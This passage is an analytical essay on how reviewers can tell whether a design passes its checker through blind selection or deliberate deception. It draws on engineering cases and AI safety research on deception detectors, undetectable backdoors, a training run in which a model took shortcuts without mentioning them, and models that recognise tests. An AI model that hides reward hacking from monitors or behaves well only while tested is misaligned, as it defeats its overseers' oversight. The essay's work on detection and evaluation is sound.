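Neural networks are harder to read because they store what they have learned in large arrays of numbers. One approach is to train a probe, a small classifier, to distinguish deceptive cases from honest ones using the network's internal activity. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a probe can work on new cases only if something recognisably similar happens inside the network each time. They imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers. Some of those answers might be deceptive, but the table would store them in the same way as the rest.

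The other example is a chess program. It may often play a discovered attack, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, even though no part of the program represents discovered attacks. The same general search produces each of these moves. A network could likewise deceive systematically without containing a part that an inspector could label "deception".

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

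For some machine-learning models, inspection fails for a mathematical reason. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir consider a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier that works normally but has a backdoor, which lets anyone with the secret key get the decision they want by slightly changing an application.

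One theorem applies to customers who can run a classifier but can't see inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, a trainer can make a backdoored version of any classifier, and no tester with a realistic amount of computing power can find even one input on which it differs from the original.

Other theorems show that, under certain conditions, customers who can read the whole model and its training data still can't distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. These theorems are narrower, because they apply only to certain simple training methods that rely on random choices, and they assume that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve. One of these problems is closely related to the lattice problems that underlie some modern encryption.

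In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues showed that undetectable backdoors can be planted in a much broader class of neural networks than earlier work had covered, provided that the seller first scrambles the network with a powerful form of cryptographic obfuscation. The same year, Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that a customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their methods require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, but the model itself can have any structure.

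A backdoor of this kind does nothing until someone who holds the key uses it. It is therefore a poor model for a brake that fails in an ordinary crosswind, because a tester could reproduce that failure without a key. An investigator would first have to find the backdoor, but could then, in principle, be fairly confident that it was deliberate, since a blind search is very unlikely to produce a working signature scheme.

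### The history of a search

A record of every candidate and its score shows how the winning design developed. A sudden jump in score is a good reason to look closer, as Feldt did when nearly perfect brakes appeared almost at once. But a jump alone doesn't distinguish an exploit from a discovery, since Luo and colleagues' agents reported thousandfold speedups of both kinds. An exploit can also grow without a jump, because raising the score by 1% in each generation multiplies it by 2.7 in 100 generations.

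The history can give more evidence about the route. The flaw described earlier is made of six changes that are useless separately, and a blind search of a million candidates has about one chance in a million of finding it. If an investigator starts out thinking there is one chance in 1,000 that an engineer planted a flaw, and that such an engineer would choose this one half the time, then finding it in the winning design makes the odds about 500 to 1 that someone planted it.

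The same reasoning applies to the brake that presses too hard. A blind search is almost certain to find that flaw, so its presence is not evidence that the engineer planned it. The odds are about 2,000 to 1 that nobody planted it.

The first calculation fails if some of the unfinished versions scored well, because selection could then have assembled the flaw piece by piece. To rule this out, the investigator needs every candidate and its score, including those that lost. A designer can also disguise a deliberate exploit as a search result by putting a finished version in the starting population. If the record includes the starting candidates and the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, someone else can repeat the run exactly, then rerun the search with fresh starting candidates to see whether selection finds the exploit without help.

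### What a model writes about its reasoning

When a language model produces the design, the record may also include the reasoning the model wrote first, which is the closest equivalent to an engineer's notes. The value of this reasoning as evidence depends on how training has affected it.

In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The episode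 is part of the background to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

If those features track the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

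The model need not have decided to hide anything. Training favoured responses that avoided the penalty, and some of those took a shortcut without discussing it. Training could have fitted the written reasoning to its checker as blindly as weeds came to resemble rice. A model that doesn't mention a flaw may therefore have never noticed it, may have noticed and concealed it, or may have lost the habit of mentioning such things during training.

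Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, according to a passage of the report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. thezvi adds that the finished model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. If so, an exploit that requires extensive reasoning is more likely than a simple one to leave a written trace.

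Training can also make the record more informative. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained models to admit when a hint in the prompt had influenced their answer, then rewarded them in further training for following hints to wrong answers. Undetected exploits made up 6% of responses from these models, compared with 88% from models that skipped the first step. The models trained to admit hints still exploited them, but their rate of admitting it reached 94%. A hint is easy to name, though, so the result may not carry over to a subtle flaw in a simulator.

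### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

A reliable deception detector based on a model's internal activity or its answers to follow-up questions would not depend on the model reasoning candidly. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show whether such a detector works. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, and most available examples are ambiguous.

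The ambiguity is partly about how much planning a behaviour involves. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with the shape of its body and can't do otherwise. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. The poker player is the only one of the three who is clearly deceiving strategically, and the only one who resembles a modelling designer. An experimenter could test whether the dog is also deceiving strategically by seeing whether it gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical.

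The same doubt arises with a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model planned this or training left it with a reflex to write more harshly about some people.

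Other examples are doubtful because the model may be playing a part rather than trying to deceive anyone. One test casts the model as an agent who guards a secret facility and has a motive to lie to the president about a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if writing a story. When researchers asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

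A prompt may also change what the model believes. When a prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini held to that identity so firmly that Smith and colleagues think it may really have changed its belief. If so, its statements about itself were mistakes rather than lies.

Labels taken from written reasoning would avoid some of these problems, since a model that writes out a plan to deceive leaves little doubt about its intent. But this method labels every case honest if the reasoning doesn't mention deception. If every shortcut in Google's run were an act of deception, a detector that caught all the shortcuts the model discussed, and only those, would score perfectly against these labels at the end of the run while missing 36.4% of the cases.

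Smith and colleagues don't rule out that detectors will work, and one trained on simple examples might also detect strategic deception. Researchers can also reduce the uncertainty by changing what a model has reason to believe and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. If a model takes actions as well as talking, its actions may contradict what it says. Finding out what a physical design will do in use is still easier, because a tester can establish that a brake stops an aircraft too violently without knowing what anyone believed.

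### The four kinds of design against each method

| | Change the simulator | Change the test's cues | Inspect the design | Read the designer's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modelled, error-fitted** (handwritten brake) | Exposes the design if the change removes the error | No effect | No hidden condition to find; an intricate exploit suggests planning | Notes or reasoning may reveal knowledge of the error; silence proves little |
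| **Selected, error-fitted** (evolved brake) | Exposes the design if the change removes the error | No effect | No hidden condition to find | Earlier candidates show how the exploit arose and spread |
| **Modelled, test-recognising** (diesel software) | Little effect unless it alters a cue | Exposes the design if testers change the right cue | May find the condition, unless cryptography hides it | Documents may reveal what the condition was for |
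| **Selected, test-recognising** (Ofria's first organisms) | Little effect unless it alters a cue | Exposes the design if testers change the right cue | May find the condition, but not a readable rule | Earlier candidates show when the response appeared; there is no plan to find |

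## What the difference changes for the person checking

A reviewer receives two brake programs with perfect scores. Feldt's search produced one, and an engineer who knew about the overflow wrote the other. On one view, the reviewer has no reason to care which is which, because a brake that presses too hard will wreck the aircraft wherever it came from. The crop-like weeds support this view, since they get past farmers without any strategy.

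The case for caring about the route rests on three premises:

- Different remedies work against each route.
- A modelling designer can prepare for repairs to the checker, and blind selection can't.
- A modelling designer may aim at harm, whereas harm from blind selection is a side effect.

If these claims are true, a reviewer who ignores whether a design looks safe because of deliberate deception or blind selection may choose the wrong remedy, trust a repaired checker too much, or underestimate the damage.

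### Does the route matter?

The two problems need different remedies. Trying fewer candidates, or taking the first acceptable one, weakens selection but does nothing to stop a deceptive engineer, who needs to submit only one design. Keeping the simulator's workings secret hampers the engineer but has no effect on a blind search. Both remedies have drawbacks, which is a reason not to use them every time, even if only the brake's behaviour matters. A smaller search finds worse brakes, and secrecy prevents an honest engineer from spotting the overflow and reporting it. If a simple random search produced the brake and nobody influenced the result, the team can publish the simulator and benefit from outside scrutiny.

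Selection can also get past a repaired checker, so the premise about repairs needs qualifying. Ofria's organisms evaded two versions of a test, and Punch's search for carbon structures broke a new physical law after the physicists had corrected their model. In both cases, selection continued or restarted using results from the repaired checker. A brake from a finished search can't adapt to a later repair. If it still scores perfectly after the team changes the simulator's number format and time step, that is good evidence in its favour. The same result is weaker evidence for an engineer's brake, because the engineer may have expected those repairs and exploited an error they don't fix.

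The emissions cases show a similar contrast. Europe's new test removed most of the gap between measured and on-road carbon dioxide emissions, but it might have done little against Volkswagen's software. After repairing a checker, a team should rescore existing designs before running a new search, because the search will start fitting designs to the checker's remaining errors.

The premise about harm is the weakest. Volkswagen's software reduced wear on its filters, and the pollution was a side effect, so a designer can anticipate what the checker will do without aiming to cause harm. Side effects can also do as much damage as sabotage, as the evolved brake would have done on a real deck.

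A hostile designer can choose when a design fails. Suppose 1,000 aircraft carry the same brake, each lands once a day, and the brake fails at random on one landing in 1,000. The operators lose about one aircraft on the first day and can ground the rest. A saboteur could make every brake work for a year and then have them all fail on the same day. An ordinary software fault could also cause this, but a search that scores each landing separately doesn't favour brakes whose failures are delayed.

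The behaviour-only view is right that two programs that are identical line by line will do identical damage, so a reviewer who approves one and rejects the other has made a mistake. How a design was produced still matters because no reviewer can observe the design in every condition, and its origin is evidence about the conditions nobody tested. With an engineer's brake, the greatest worry is a condition the engineer knew the tests would leave out, while with an evolved brake it is a condition in which the simulator makes the design look safer than it is.

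Whether a design came from deliberate deception or blind selection also affects what a reviewer should check after a failure. In both cases, the overflow casts doubt on every brake the simulator approved. If an engineer exploited it deliberately, everything else that engineer submitted is in doubt too, including designs that passed in other simulators.

### Noise where the simulator is weak

One remedy for blind selection is to make the simulator unreliable wherever it is likely to be wrong. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, separates the features a robot needs for its task, which must be modelled reasonably well, from everything else in the simulator. The simulator varies the rest at random from one trial to the next. A controller that relies on any of these varying features does well in some trials and badly in others, so it loses to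 one that relies only on what the task needs. The needed features also vary slightly, which favours controllers that tolerate small errors.

Jakobi tested the method on a small two-wheeled robot that had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp shining from one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator simulated the junction by moving the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another, which left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. When the robot's sensors came within range of that wall, the simulator gave them high, low or random readings that varied from trial to trial. Evolution took about four hours on one computer, but would have taken more than 17 months if every trial had used the real robot. The evolved controller succeeded in all 60 real trials, including 20 in a corridor narrower than any in the simulation.

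The noise has to change between trials. In the earlier experiments with doubled noise, the extra noise was in every trial, and controllers evolved to use it. They scored reliably in simulation but failed on the real robot.

Jakobi says the hardest step is identifying what to vary, and Mouret and colleagues object that the method includes no general way to do this. Nobody would have listed Feldt's overflow, for example. But noise can still expose an unlisted error if the error depends on an exact value. In the earlier 16-bit example, the simulator records a force of 65,536 units as zero. If the limit is 300 units and the simulator varies the peak force on each landing by up to 10% before storing it, the recorded force stays within the limit on only about one landing in 44.

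A modelling designer who knows which conditions the simulator varies can exploit one that it doesn't. For example, if the simulator leaves out wind, adding noise to the braking forces won't expose a brake built to fail in a crosswind.

Robot developers now use a broader version of this idea, called domain randomisation. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes one form that varies a scene's appearance, such as lighting and textures, and another that varies its physics, such as masses and friction. According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), robots trained with the basic method tend to do worse in reality than those trained with adaptive versions, the most advanced of which use real-world data to guide the simulation.

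Another option is to make the simulator harsher than reality. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) proposes giving simulated robot swarms weaker abilities and a more difficult environment than real swarms have, so that success in simulation may be enough to predict success in reality. A simulator that was harsher in every respect would protect against both deliberate deception and blind selection, but somebody has to know which changes make it harsher. For example, heavier simulated aircraft would seem to make a brake's task harder, but they would also require larger forces, which Feldt's simulator might have recorded as zero.

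### Learning where to trust the simulator

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux used a few real trials to learn where the simulator is accurate. Mouret and colleagues describe this transferability approach, in which a statistical model predicts how closely a design's real behaviour will match its simulated behaviour. The search then selects for designs with both a high score and a good predicted match.

For the four-legged robot, the predictor used three features of the simulated walk: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading. Every 20 generations, the team picked the candidate most unlike the others, ran it on the real robot and updated the predictor. A full search of 200 generations needed only about ten real trials.

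The chosen gaits covered nearly the same distance in reality as in simulation. They also went further on the real robot than gaits from any other method in the comparison, including a search that ran directly on the robot with 20 trials. The approach found good gaits that the simulator represented accurately, but not the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres.

A few trials can be enough because predicting that a simulator will be wrong is often easier than predicting what the robot will do. The checker needs a model of the robot's mechanics to predict how far a new gait will carry it, but may need only a rule that gaits above a certain frequency don't transfer to predict a mismatch.

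This helps against blind selection as long as designs that score alike on the predictor's three features also transfer to the real robot about equally well. A designer who knows those features could break that link by submitting a gait that matches a trusted one on all three but relies on unrealistic contact between the feet and the ground. The reviewer can expose that gait by running it on the robot, but a design that can detect when it is being tested might behave well in that trial too.

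*Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (Howison, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that combined noise with real trials to design robots made of living tissue. Simulated designs first went through a filter that added noise to their control systems. The researchers then measured how designs performed in reality and fed the results back into the simulation as constraints. Howison and colleagues warn that such methods are still limited by the simulator's accuracy, because they can't produce a working robot from a part of the design space that nobody can simulate well.

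### A second simulator kept out of the search

A second simulator can replace some real trials if its errors differ from the first one's, even if it is no more realistic. Designs that a search has fitted to one simulator can perform worse in another of similar complexity, and their ranking can change.

Some researchers use two simulators during development. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, did this to evolve whole-body motion for a humanoid robot. But if a search receives scores from both simulators, it will favour designs that exploit the errors the simulators share. To get an independent check, the team has to keep one simulator out of the search and run only finished designs in it.

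Suppose the main simulator has 20 errors that could each let a bad brake pass, and the second simulator shares two of them. If a search is equally likely to fit a bad brake to any of the 20, that brake has a 10% chance of also passing in the second simulator. An engineer who knows both simulators can choose a shared error, and the brake will pass in both every time. An engineer who knows only the main simulator has the same 10% chance as the search, unless they can guess which errors are shared.

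The second simulator becomes less useful if the team keeps searching until something passes it, because the team is then running a slow search against that simulator too. If each bad brake has a 10% chance of passing, one will get through after ten attempts on average.

### Tests that resemble real use

A second simulator won't expose a design that recognises tests if both simulators contain the same cues. Evaluators can try to remove those cues by making a test look like ordinary use.

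OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests new models on real conversations before release, using a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take conversations that people had with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated grader counts various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each will occur after release.

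The simulated conversations were hard to tell from real ones. The researchers used a model to judge whether each transcript came from a test. It classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of conventional tests.

In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted seven. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

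The largest error for that model concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Changes in what users ask about mattered less.

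Replaying ordinary conversations can reveal habits that training has selected blindly, including ones nobody thought to test for. Williams and colleagues report that replay would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of the first model that did it. Replay is a weaker safeguard against a model that plans around tests. Conversations after release will contain references to events that happened after the replayed ones, so a model could behave well until it saw such a reference. Rare failures are also easy to miss, whatever their origin. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

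AI agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because an unreleased agent could do real damage if it acted on live systems. So the OpenAI team had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitator the original code, records of past tool responses and other help, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

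Some people doubt that any imitation could fool a far more capable system. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a plan to train an AI in a small simulation and then release it into larger ones, so that it can't be sure whether it has reached reality. The supplement argues that a very capable AI would be sure, because reality is detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Reality also responds to the AI's actions in ways that are hard to fake. If the AI made a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, a billion trades made with human intelligence might follow within a day, and its makers could not invent them all convincingly.

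If this is right, such a system could behave well until it recognised real use, and more tests would not help. But the argument applies to a system that can observe a great deal. A brake program receives only a few sensor readings, which a tester can record and replay. Testers can also restrict a system's real inputs to ones that match the tests, as Kovařík and colleagues suggest, though the system can then do less.

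Kovařík and colleagues think that realistic tests could become easy to build, prohibitively difficult or something in between, and they call for experiments to find out. More capable AI should help people build such tests, but it should also be better at distinguishing them from reality.

### When the first full trial could be a catastrophe

Nobody can safely test the finished design of a device like the Bravo bomb to see whether the simulator was right. Most of the remedies are still available, but without their most direct check against reality.

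| Remedy | Against blind selection | Against a modelling designer | If no full trial is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer candidates, or the first acceptable one** | Strong | No effect | Unchanged |
| **Secrecy about the checker** | Little effect | Helps until the designer learns or guesses how it works | Unchanged |
| **Noise that changes between trials** | Strong where it covers the error | Weak if the designer knows what varies | Unchanged, but nobody can confirm that it was enough |
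| **Transferability** | Strong for designs like those already tried | Weak if the designer knows how the prediction works | Limited to parts and small versions |
| **Held-back simulator** | Strong if its errors differ | Weak if the designer knows it too | Unchanged, but shared errors stay hidden |
| **Tests that resemble real use** | Good for common failures | Removes many cues | Limited to imitations of real use |

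The safe horizon would protect against both deliberate deception and blind selection, but it requires a limit on the simulator's worst error, which is hard to establish for conditions nobody can test. Real-world evidence then has to come from testing parts of the design or smaller versions of it.

Testing parts of a design can reveal errors in the simulator. For example, laboratory measurements of how Bravo's fuel reacts might have revealed the planners' mistake, if anyone had doubted their assumption. A team that finds such an error can correct the simulator and rescore the finished design. If a blind search produced the design, the new score is good evidence about the tested part, because the search didn't use the laboratory results.

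Testing parts separately gives much weaker evidence about how they work together. A design with 20 parts has 190 pairs, and a search that scores only the whole design can exploit an error in how the simulator treats any of them. A modelling designer can deliberately place the fault in such an interaction, so that every part passes on its own. The designer could also supply specially made parts for the trial, although the reviewer can prevent that by taking parts at random from the finished product. If a part contains software, the software may detect that it is being tested because the rest of the machine is missing.

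A small version tests the parts together, but some physical effects change with size. If an aircraft and its brake double in every dimension, a landing at the same speed releases eight times as much energy, but the brake has only four times as much surface to shed the heat. A half-size brake might therefore stay cool when the full-size one would overheat, whether the design came from deliberate deception or blind selection. Aljalbout and colleagues list heat among the effects that simulators often overlook, so the problem may not show up in simulation either. A short trial will also miss most wear.

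Feldt's evolved brake would probably have failed a small-scale trial because it pressed far too hard. But an engineer who expected such a trial could write a program that passes it by braking gently with light loads, yet still brakes violently with heavy ones.

The team could also approach full size in stages, at 1%, 10% and 50% of the full load, and stop if the measurements began to differ from the predictions. After a blind search, a fault might show up as a growing difference, though an abrupt error such as an overflow could stay hidden until the last step. A modelling designer can make sure the fault stays hidden by setting it to begin just below the full load. Adding stages or keeping them secret helps only a little, because the full-size run always has the heaviest load anyone has tried. A reviewer who suspects this has to look for the threshold in the design or for evidence of it in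 the designer's records.
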